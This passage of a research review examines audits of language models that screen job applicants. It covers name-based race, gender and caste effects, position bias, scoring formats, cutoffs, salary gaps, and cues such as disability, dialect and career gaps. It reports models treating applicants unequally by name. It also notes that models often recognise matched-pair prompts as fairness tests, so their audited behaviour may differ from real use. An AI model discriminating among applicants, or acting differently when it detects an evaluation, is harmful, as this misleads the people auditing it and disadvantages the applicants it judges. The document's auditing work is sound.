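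GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so a gap of 0.303 on a 100-point scale could mean that about 6 in every 100 Black men scored five points lower while everyone else's score stayed the same. An and colleagues calculated the effect if employers took everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of the applicants. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than those of similar white men, while Black women's would be 1.7 points higher and white women's 1.4 points higher. About 14 in every 1,000 Black men would lose their place because of their name. The impact ratio would be about 0.96, so the four-fifths rule would not flag the gap.

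A test that compared only Black with white applicants would have nearly missed the penalty for Black men, because the advantage for Black women almost cancelled it. Averaged over both sexes, Black applicants scored just 0.074 points lower, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. Among the human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the penalty for a Black name was larger for women than for men.

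An and colleagues later extended the experiment to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and published the results in PNAS Nexus in 2025. In their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), they report that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men below white men.

A model that favours a group in hiring may still offer it lower pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on 120 real resumes, asking whether to hire each candidate, how qualified they were and what salary to offer. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they tended to rate women as better qualified. Yet most of them offered women lower salaries, with an overall gap of less than three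 cents on the dollar. An audit that checked only hiring decisions would have missed this pay gap.

### Fourteen models under one design

These experiments used different resumes, names and questions, so their results are hard to compare. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same test, based on Kline and colleagues' experiment. They created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level US jobs, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

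The test was simpler than real screening in some ways. The prompt included the employer, job title, location and date of the advert, but no list of requirements. The model had to answer in one word, and the researchers turned off the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 models can do before answering.

The analysis uses McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. The test counts only the pairs in which one applicant gets a yes and the other a no, because pairs with matching answers don't show which name the model favours. If race made no difference, the applicant with the white name would get the yes in about half of the counted pairs.

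With GPT-3.5-turbo, the white name won 953 split pairs and the Black name won 443. The gap in callback rates is the difference between those counts, divided by the number of all pairs:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points

The test statistic compares the same difference with the number of split pairs. Subtracting 1 is a small correction for working with whole numbers:

test statistic = (953 − 443 − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

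A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so 186 practically rules out luck. The four pairs for each advert are related, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests, so Gao and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole adverts with all their pairs. The gap stayed between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

They describe this gap as larger than the human one, which they put at 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues' main estimate is 2.1 points, so GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was about the same as the human employers'. Equal gaps can still have different consequences, and GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants, far more than the employers did. It rejected about 10% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones, so a Black applicant was roughly a quarter more likely to be rejected.

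Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap in either direction. Two of the nine results would not be significant under a stricter standard that accounts for testing so many models.

For the gender comparison, Gao and colleagues used 48,048 pairs and 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and the remaining two had no clear gap.

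The table shows nine of the models. A positive gap favours white names or men, a negative gap favours Black names or women, and an asterisk marks a gap that chance could explain. The split pairs come from the race test.

| Model | Released | Said yes in race test | Race gap (points) | Split pairs | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
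| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | 7.4% | +0.11* |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

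Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap is the only one in the study that fails the four-fifths rule. The model passed about 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79.

A model can respond to names even when its average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 7.4% of its pairs, a larger share than GPT-3.5-turbo did. These splits favored white names 871 times and Black names 904 times, so they nearly canceled out in the average, but an individual applicant could still lose an interview.

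Some of these splits may be unrelated to race. The model could react to one particular name, or a hosted model could give a slightly different answer when asked the same question twice. Gao and colleagues didn't report a control test with two white names, which would show how often any change of name alters the decision. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) used a resume with no name as a control. One version of Google's Gemini scored a weak resume lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with none, an effect that a comparison between the groups could miss.

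### Did the direction change between generations?

Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias reversed direction between the models of 2023 and those that came later. This fits the OpenAI models they tested well, since GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names, and GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap. They suggest the cause is post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. On this view, early models repeated patterns in that text, and developers' efforts to remove them went too far before improving. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect post-training. A direct test would compare the same model before and after that stage, but Gao and colleagues compared only finished models.

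The evidence for the starting point is thin, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the comparison. Other researchers got different results from GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured women and minority applicants, while An and colleagues found that it favoured women but penalised Black men. These experiments used different questions and resumes, and possibly different versions of the model. The pro-white, pro-male result may therefore reflect GPT-3.5-turbo under one set of instructions more than 2023 models in general.

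Gao and colleagues also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and take this as a sign of a common cause. That pattern again depends on one old model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3, but it falls to roughly zero when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

Other experiments don't show a clear switch in 2024 either. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about named people, and the advice tended to disadvantage names associated with women and racial minorities. *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found racial gaps in different directions for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. In An and colleagues' later tests, models from 2024 penalized Black men. Gao and colleagues' published results combine Black men with Black women, so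 an advantage for the women could hide a penalty for the men.

We can be more confident that newer models, on average, rarely show the traditional preference for white or male applicants in yes-or-no screening. A preference for Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment, and US law against disparate treatment protects white and male applicants too. An employer can't defend such a gap by pointing out that human recruiters have the opposite preference.

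### Japanese names and other local signals

Nearly all of this evidence uses American names and English-language resumes. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference for women also appears in Japan, where women hold about 11% of managerial posts. They took 60 real, anonymised resumes from the finance and healthcare sectors and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them as *rirekisho*, the standard Japanese resume form. Each resume appeared under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the common surname Sato. Five models, instructed in Japanese, scored the candidates from 1 to 10.

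Women scored 0.162 points higher on average, equivalent to an extra point for about one woman in six. The preference was clearest in GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was weaker in DeepSeek-V3, and in Llama 3.3 70B it was small enough that it could be due to chance. It appeared for all four jobs and was largest for secretaries and smallest for nurses, so the models don't seem to be simply favoring women for jobs that men dominate.

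The study is good evidence that the preference doesn't depend on the English language or on American resume conventions. It is weaker evidence about real Japanese applicants, because the resumes came from an English-language collection and the careers in them may not be typical of Japan. It also tested only gender.

Names in other countries can signal things that American and Japanese names don't, such as caste, which an Indian surname can indicate. A model that treats Emily and Lakisha alike could still treat two Indian surnames differently, because it learned what Indian surnames suggest from other texts, and its developers may have paid less attention to them. An Indian employer would need to test with Indian surnames, preferably from several regions, because what a surname suggests can vary from one region to another.

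### Models from 2025 and 2026

Gao and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence on race for recent models. Among the 2025 and 2026 models they tested, the largest clear racial gap was 1.60 points in favour of Black names, in GLM-5.1, and the largest clear gender gap was 2.12 points in favour of women, in DeepSeek-V3.1. Gaps of this size matter when millions of people apply, but they are far smaller than a reader might expect from Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1%.

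Even a recent model that shows little or no gap with one question or kind of resume can show a gap with another. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated men and women almost equally in Gao and colleagues' yes-or-no test, but it clearly favoured women when Hoffstedde and colleagues asked for scores in Japanese. The job advert can also matter. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive wording led some models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them.

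The recent models in these experiments are also mostly small or cheap, such as GPT-5.4-mini, Gemma-4-31B and Grok-4.1-fast. The results are still relevant, since a company that screens millions of resumes has good reason to use a cheap model. But the experiments don't include the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were selling at the end of 2026. The results for GPT-5.4-mini also don't show how it behaves when allowed to reason before answering. More reasoning could make it focus on qualifications, or give it more opportunity to react to the name.

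The experiments also tested the models directly, not the products that vendors build around them. A vendor may remove names, add its own instructions or combine the model's score with other information, and any of these could change the gap. A vendor or employer could run the same test on its own system at little cost. Gao and colleagues' race test needed 48,048 one-word answers from each model and no data from real applicants.

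## Why do the name experiments disagree?

Some models favour white men's names, others favour women's or Black applicants' names, and some show no clear preference. The best evidence on why the results differ comes from experiments that change one part of the test and keep the rest fixed. They suggest that the results depend a good deal on the form of the answer and little on small changes of wording.

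### Type and age of the model

Wilson and Caliskan's embedding models mostly favoured white names, while most of the newer instructed models in Gao and colleagues' test favoured Black names. The type of model could explain the difference, but neither team gave the same resumes to both types. Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% figure is the share of tests that favoured white names, and it doesn't measure how strong the preference was. A model can favour one group often while barely changing the ranking. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) tested newer embedding models and found that gendered wording in English produced extreme values on a measure of direction but shifted ranks by less than one place. That test didn't use names, so it doesn't refute the racial result.

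The age of the model probably matters too, although the evidence for a reversal comes from a single model from 2023. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and fixed their main analysis before collecting data. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated job applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than the same applications with white names, a gap that was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The gap in yes-or-no answers was 0.2 percentage points, which chance could explain.

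One of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, was also in Gao and colleagues' test, where it favoured Black names. Its ratings leaned the same way in Vohra and Ravikiran's test, though not clearly. For this model, at least, the two tests' results don't contradict each other, even though their designs are quite different.

### Wording of the instructions

Vohra and Ravikiran also tried two paraphrases of their rating instruction. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the wording had an effect of 0.02 points or less. Without that comparison, the new wording seemed to put Black applicants about 0.4 points behind white ones, because the names in this part of the experiment were not evenly spread over the applications. The applications that now carried Black names had already averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those that now carried white names.

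The same mistake, an accidental link between names and resume quality, could produce a gap in any of these experiments. The corrected result doesn't rule out larger effects from more detailed prompts, such as ones that describe the company, because both paraphrases were short and close in meaning to the original.

### Six ways to ask about the same resume

Roy and colleagues tested the effect of the answer's form most thoroughly. For each of 14 jobs in India, they started with a resume that had only the required qualifications. They then made 14 more versions of it by removing up to three of those qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones, for a total of 210 resumes. Four models judged every resume 20 times.

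The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which the average judgment fell after the researchers removed three required qualifications.

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

Scores tracked qualifications much better than pass-or-fail answers did. If a model gives the same pass-or-fail answer after three required qualifications are removed, changing the name is unlikely to alter that answer either. Two researchers could therefore test the same model and disagree about its bias because one asked for a pass-or-fail answer and the other asked for a score.

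The checklist, in which the model marked each qualification as present, absent or unclear, was not always reliable. All four models reliably detected added qualifications, but MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of removals, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Roy and colleagues then added names, making 80 versions of each resume with surnames that did or didn't indicate membership of the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting. They also tested 400 first names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people, and again found no significant differences for three of the models.

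Nemotron-3-Ultra was the exception, with 29 significant differences between groups. If the researchers ran every comparison for all 14 jobs, that is 29 of 1,260 comparisons. In one case, the same orthopaedic surgeon's resume had a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. Both scores are well above 56, the cutoff that best matched this model's own yes-or-no answers, so a pass-or-fail test would probably have missed the difference. The difference could still affect who gets an interview if an employer interviews only the top few applicants.

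Some individual scores differed far more. With two qualifications missing from a software engineer's resume, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, though both had scored 85 with the full resume. Nadar is the surname from the protected group. Roy and colleagues picked out such pairs after seeing the results, and in another pair the name from the protected group scored higher, so these pairs are better evidence of erratic scoring than of a consistent penalty.

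### Comparing candidates side by side

A model that must choose between two similar candidates can turn a tiny preference into a decision. If it would score one resume 8.0 and the other 8.1, the second candidate wins every time, even though the gap is negligible. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of resumes for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they rated the resumes one at a time, however, women's average advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no single model showed a significant gap.

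Position mattered more than gender in the same experiment. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured the first position. Roy and colleagues found the opposite in their four models, which picked the stronger resume much more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest resume did best when it was listed last.

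The direction of the effect therefore isn't a fixed property of language models. An experimenter can cancel the effect by showing every pair in both orders, as Rozado did with names. That is harder for an employer, since even four resumes have 24 possible orders. If the employer lists applicants alphabetically, the effect could also help or hurt ethnic groups whose surnames cluster at one end of the alphabet.

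The results also depend on whether the model may declare a tie. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave nine models pairs of resumes that differed in short passages hinting at cultural background. When the models had to pick a winner, the selection rate for the other backgrounds was 0.39 times the Anglo rate, which looks like severe discrimination. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94% of pairs. When they scored resumes one at a time, the groups differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

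Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 spurious. That criticism seems right if the figure is taken as a measure of how strongly the models prefer Anglo applicants, but a hiring product that has to rank near-identical applicants would also force the models to choose.

Ties are also hard to interpret. Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied every set of four applications that differed only in the race suggested by the name, but they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby. The instruction allowed equal ranks, so these ties aren't evidence about race in particular. The researchers therefore also had the models rank applications of different quality, rotating the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and list position. They found no racial gap in these rankings, and with extra data they could rule out an average penalty for Black applicants of more than 0.052 places. For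 comparison, being listed first improved an application's rank by 0.11 places.

Vohra and Ravikiran designed the experiment to test an earlier finding about charitable aid. In that earlier work, models favoured minority applicants when rating them but penalised some of them when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring. The form of the answer can evidently change the size of a gap, but there is only weak evidence that it changes which group is favoured.

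### How a cutoff enlarges a gap

Employers turn scores into decisions with a cutoff, and the same gap in scores can produce very different impact ratios. Suppose that the scores of two groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations below group A's. If the cutoff is c standard deviations above group A's average, then

impact ratio = chance that a standard normal value exceeds c + 0.2 / chance that it exceeds c

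To pass half of group A, the employer sets c at 0. The chance of exceeding 0.2 is 42.1%, so the ratio is 42.1 / 50 = 0.84. To pass only a tenth of group A, it sets c at 1.28. The chance of exceeding 1.48 is 6.9%, and the ratio falls to 0.69.

| Group A passing | Group B passing | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | 4.0 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 7.9 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 3.1 | 0.69 |
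| 1% | 0.58% | 0.4 | 0.58 |

The scoring is equally biased in every row, but only the last two rows fail the four-fifths rule. The gap in percentage points is largest in the middle of the table and shrinks as the screen becomes more selective, even though the ratio gets worse. So researchers who report points can disagree with those who report ratios about which screen is worse. The models in Gao and colleagues' test approved from 25% to 91% of applicants, which makes their gaps in points hard to compare.

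Most of the recent gaps between names are much smaller than 0.2 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran's rating gap was about 0.04, which would give a ratio of 0.93 at the one-in-ten cutoff if the scores were normally distributed. Real scores often bunch at a few round numbers, so a small change in the cutoff can matter more than this calculation suggests.

Even with the same model, further training can change how many candidates pass a given cutoff. In *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026), 6.2% of scored candidates received 60 or higher with a standard English embedding model, and 95.0% did after further training. For an employer with a cutoff of 60, the impact ratio could have changed as well.

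### What else a name conveys

A name can suggest class, age or foreignness as well as race and sex, and models differ in what they infer. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models about the names used in one such test. All four identified the intended race every time, but one rated 93% of the Black-associated names as lower in social status, and a Qwen model rated none that way. Two of the models also rated the Black-associated names as the least familiar. The same names therefore signal race and class to one model and mainly race to another. To separate race from class, researchers would need names that differ in perceived race but match in perceived status.

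These associations don't necessarily affect decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) distinguishes between the two, since a model may link a surname with elite universities and still give the applicant no advantage. The number of names matters too. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tested how models judge start-up founders, used only three names for each combination of sex and origin, so the effect of one unusual name could be mistaken for an effect of origin. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 pairs of first name and surname, and leaving out any one pair barely changed their results.

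### Neutral because it can't judge

A screener that gave every applicant the same score would pass any test based on names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* argues that some apparently fair models come close to this. Its author, Kevin Webster, gave 13 versions of consumer chatbots from 2025 a resume in human resources, one in finance and one in banking call centres, and asked for scores out of 100. For a human resources job, the standard version of Grok scored them 92, 89 and 92, while the standard version of ChatGPT scored them 83, 24 and 61.

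On the finance and human resources resumes, each submitted for a matching job, Grok's average scores were the same for every group of names and for resumes with no name. This is weak evidence of neutrality, because Grok scored nearly all of these resumes near the top. It gave 92 to a service worker's resume stuffed with irrelevant finance terms and 15 to a similar one without them, so it could distinguish between resumes, but it did so by vocabulary rather than relevant experience.

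A neutral result is not enough to establish fairness, but that doesn't mean neutral models are usually incompetent. ChatGPT's standard version was the best at matching resumes to jobs, and its average scores for the six groups of names differed by at most about two points on each resume. Incompetent models aren't always neutral, either. A version of Mistral's Le Chat that was also misled by the finance terms gave different groups average scores up to 4.5 points apart on the finance resume. Because there were only three main resumes, these results demonstrate the problem better than they rank the products.

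Researchers can guard against false neutrality by testing changes to qualifications as well as names. A finding that names make no difference is informative if removing a required qualification does change the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores showed no significant name differences, which is informative because they fell in all 14 jobs when three qualifications were removed. Nemotron-3-Ultra's pass-or-fail answers changed in only two of those jobs, so an auditor would learn very little about the effect of names from them.

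### From a simulated audit to a vendor's product

A simulated audit can show that a name changes the output of a particular model under particular instructions. A large enough audit can also put an upper limit on the average effect. To check how small a gap their ranking test could detect, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to data from a medical version of the test. It measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. Without such a check, a finding of no bias may only mean that the test was too weak to detect bias.

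The models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a side-by-side comparison of identical applications was for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias, compared with none for single applications. Side-by-side tests with obviously matched resumes are therefore the least reliable guide to how a model treats real applicants.

A vendor's product adds steps that a test of the bare model leaves out. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied one such step, summarizing resumes, by having four older models write nearly a million summaries of invented resumes under different names. The factual sentences stayed largely the same, but the sentence assessing the candidate's fit sometimes varied with the name. When a model made simulated hiring decisions from these summaries, the names no longer helped or hurt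 any group consistently. They still changed individual decisions in both directions, which an audit of group averages could miss.

Running the test on the product itself, with the employer's own job requirements, settings and cutoff, would avoid much of this uncertainty. The result would hold only until the vendor changed the model or the employer changed the settings, and it wouldn't measure the impact ratio among real applicants. A simulated audit of GPT-5.6 Terra is even weaker evidence about a company such as Workday. Neither side in *Mobley* could rely on such an audit without showing that the challenged features use a similar model in a similar way.

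## What else in an application changes a language model's judgment?

Even without a name, a resume may reveal the applicant's sex, race, age or disability to a language model, for example through pronouns, a women's college, a scholarship for disabled students or a graduation date. Features unrelated to the applicant's ability, such as which program polished the text, can also change the result. Researchers have tested these cues less often than names, and mostly on older or smaller models.

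### Gendered names and gendered descriptions

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) changed several cues at once. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised resumes, one for every combination of two sexes and six groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white). Work history, education and skills stayed the same. Each version had a name with a title (Mr, Mrs or Ms), pronouns, a clause about memberships, and a few descriptive phrases that followed gender stereotypes, such as "decisive" for a man or "empathetic" for a woman.

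Five models estimated a salary for the male and female versions of each application, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. In most of the recent shortlisting experiments, models slightly favoured women, but a model can favour women when shortlisting and still suggest lower salaries for them. Gerszberg and colleagues also found that some older models were more willing to hire women but offered them less pay.

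To find out which cues mattered, Keita and colleagues combined each name line (name, title and pronouns) with each set of descriptive phrases in 300 of the resumes, so some versions had a man's name with the phrases meant for women, and others the reverse. The table shows how much the male-typed cues raised the salary estimates of four models in the recruiter role. An asterisk marks an effect that chance could explain.

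| Model | Male name line | Male-typed phrases | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In the senior expert role, the phrases raised salaries in all four models, but the name line had a clear effect only in Llama. Where the name line mattered, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, so an employer who deleted it would leave the rest of the gap in place.

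The effect of the phrases isn't necessarily sex bias. A man described as empathetic generally got a lower pay estimate too, and some of the phrases associated with men, such as "senior manager", suggest seniority that an employer might reasonably pay for. But if referees and applicants tend to describe women in warmer and less forceful terms, women will get lower estimates from a model that lowers its estimates for those terms.

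The models also suggested ten job titles for each version. Their first suggestion was slightly more likely to be managerial for men than for women, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. This is a clearer sign of steering than the small overlap between the lists for men and women. In a small check with GPT-4o-mini, two answers to an identical prompt differed about as much as the answers for a man and a woman.

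Differences between racial groups varied from model to model. They are hard to interpret because each group had its own clause about memberships, and for some groups the clause mentioned a language, which can be useful in some jobs. Several of the models are old. OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the salary gap is weak evidence about the strongest models on sale at the end of 2026.

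### Disability and dialect

Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, tested the effect of adding disability-related awards to a resume. According to Keita and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 ranked the resume lower than an otherwise identical one without the awards. Awards are achievements, so a neutral screener should have ranked the resume with them at least as high. Applicants can avoid the penalty by leaving the awards out, but then they get no credit for them.

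In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose among candidates with the same education, experience and qualifications. Some candidates reported a disability, some reported none, and some declined to say. All three models most often chose candidates who reported no disability. Candidates who declined to say did better than those who reported a disability with Llama 3.2 and Mistral, but worse with GPT-4o-mini, so a disabled applicant who doesn't know which model an employer uses can't tell whether disclosing or declining to say is safer. The models' responses often included the assumption that a disabled person would need accommodations or couldn't adapt to the workplace.

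Employers can keep the answer to a disability question away from the model, but an award or membership listed elsewhere in the resume may still reveal a disability.

The way applicants write can affect a model's judgment even when the application doesn't mention their group. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in Nature by Hofmann and colleagues, in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. Training the models to give answers that people prefer hid this bias on the surface, so a model could give unobjectionable answers to direct questions about race and still treat speakers of the dialect worse. Resumes usually contain little dialect, so the finding matters more for cover letters, written answers and interview transcripts. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may respond differently.

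### Age and career gaps

A review of correspondence experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which Keita and colleagues cite, found that human employers discriminated against older and disabled candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

A resume with no date of birth can still reveal age through its graduation dates and the length of the work history. So can a first name, because names go in and out of fashion. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) built these clues into a large set of test resumes, drawing first names from US records by sex and age and deriving graduation years from the applicant's age. But it measured only the effects of sex and race, and none of its applicants was over 44, so its results can't show how a model treats most of the people who joined the age claim against Workday. The ManpowerGroup test altered signs of age and found score changes within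 its tolerance, but it covered only invented candidates in one embedding pipeline.

An employer could delete all dates, but the model would then have no information about how recent a skill was or how long the applicant had used it.

Dates also reveal career gaps. *Quantifying the Impact of Human Capital, Job History, and Language Factors* (2021) measured the largest gap on a resume as the longest interval, in months, between the end of one job and the start of the next. It lists maternity leave, medical problems and imprisonment among the possible causes. Software that uses only the number of months can't tell these causes apart, so a penalty for gaps falls on mothers and people who have been ill, even if the software doesn't use sex or health. One plaintiff in *Mobley* makes a similar allegation about disability.

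*BiasLab* (2026) presented ten models with the statement that candidates with resume gaps perform as well as others, and with its opposite. All ten favoured the first statement, but a model that does so when asked directly could still give a lower score to a resume with a gap. *BiasLab* also reports that no known published study had directly established whether people with gaps perform equally well once hired. An employer that wants to penalise gaps would need its own evidence that they matter for the job.

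### Proxies and qualifications

A feature that is more common in one group can be a proxy for that group or a qualification the job requires. A surname is a proxy when it affects the decision because of what it suggests about the person's group. A surgeon's licence is a qualification, even if some groups are less likely to have one. A model that responds to either can produce the same gap in average scores between groups.

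Yu and colleagues tried to measure the two separately. They treated education and years of experience as qualifications, and name and home state as proxies. Putting random names on real resumes would break the usual links between these features, so they built 60,884 resumes for five occupations in which the features varied together roughly as they do in the US population. Models scored each resume from 0 to 100, and the analysis split the average gap between groups into three parts:

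total gap = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The analysis estimates the effect through qualifications, for example, by calculating how scores would change if women had the education and experience typical of otherwise similar men but kept their own names and home states. Suppose men score 1 point higher on average. Their greater experience might raise their scores by 3 points while the model's response to their names lowers them by 2. An audit that measured only the total gap would find a small difference and miss both effects.

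Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, resume format and protected characteristic (sex or race). Qualifications and proxies both had a clear effect in 53 of them. Only qualifications did in six, and only proxies did in another six. In six combinations, the direct and indirect effects also ran in opposite directions and left no clear total gap. These counts don't show whether the effects were large enough to change who gets an interview.

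The direct effects are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the resume neither stated the applicant's sex or race nor included a photo. A model can learn these characteristics only from the resume, so the effect must have come through the name or some other feature. The analysis sorted rare categories into broader groups, and if it did this with names, some of their influence may have been counted in the direct effect. The result still supports the view that removing explicit labels isn't enough, but it doesn't show which clue the models used.

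Someone also has to decide which features count as qualifications, and statistics can't settle that. Home state is usually irrelevant, but it may matter if the job needs a state licence. Experience is usually relevant, but if a job needs two years of it, someone with fifteen may not do the job any better. If a model keeps adding points for each extra year, it disadvantages people who took time out to raise children, and the employer can't justify that just by showing that some experience is necessary.

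### The wording of the job advert

The employer's own text can also change how a model treats different groups. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* tested this for men and women with 40 invented job adverts. Half described jobs such as senior sales strategist in competitive language, and half described jobs such as patient care coordinator in cooperative language. Six small models rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a man or a woman.

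Women averaged 6.72 for the competitive adverts and 7.53 for the cooperative ones. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that could be due to chance. The models' main tendency was to steer women towards cooperative jobs, since women scored 0.42 points above men for the cooperative adverts and only 0.13 below them for the competitive ones. The study instead describes the pattern as a penalty for women in competitive adverts. The pattern remained when the models received only the description, and disappeared when they received only the job title.

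For race, the study used 20 pairs of adverts with the same job title. One advert in each pair welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit". Black candidates averaged 8.45 with the welcoming advert and 6.25 with the other, while white candidates averaged 7.16 and 6.16. The language of cultural fit therefore cut Black candidates' average lead from 1.29 points to 0.09. Mistral, however, rated non-white candidates 1.27 points below white candidates when the advert stressed fit.

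These effects are probably larger than they would be in real screening. The candidate descriptions gave no work history or skills, only a label for sex or race and a line saying the person was exploring new jobs, so the models had little else to respond to. The task was also closer to a job site choosing which adverts to show someone than to an employer choosing whom to interview.

### Machine-written resumes

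Many applicants now have a language model write or polish their resumes, which changes the style even when the facts stay the same. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested how much style matters. Chen and Xiao invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each record in five forms, including plain bullet points, AI-polished prose and text with a garbled layout. Six small models scored the resumes one at a time, and Chen and Xiao checked whether the form changed which of two candidates scored higher.

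The result changed in 29.6% of comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the six models at recognising the stronger candidate, and in 41.4% for Mistral-7B. These changes include moves from a tie to a preference as well as full reversals, and some corrected a mistake. The experiment shows that style affects decisions, but not which style helps a candidate.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested for self-preference, a language model's tendency to rate text written by itself or a similar model above other text. They took 2,245 resumes that people had written before language models became common, removed the summary from each, and had nine models write new ones from the rest of the resume. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, seeing only the two summaries in random order.

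self-preference = chance of choosing its own text − chance of choosing the other text

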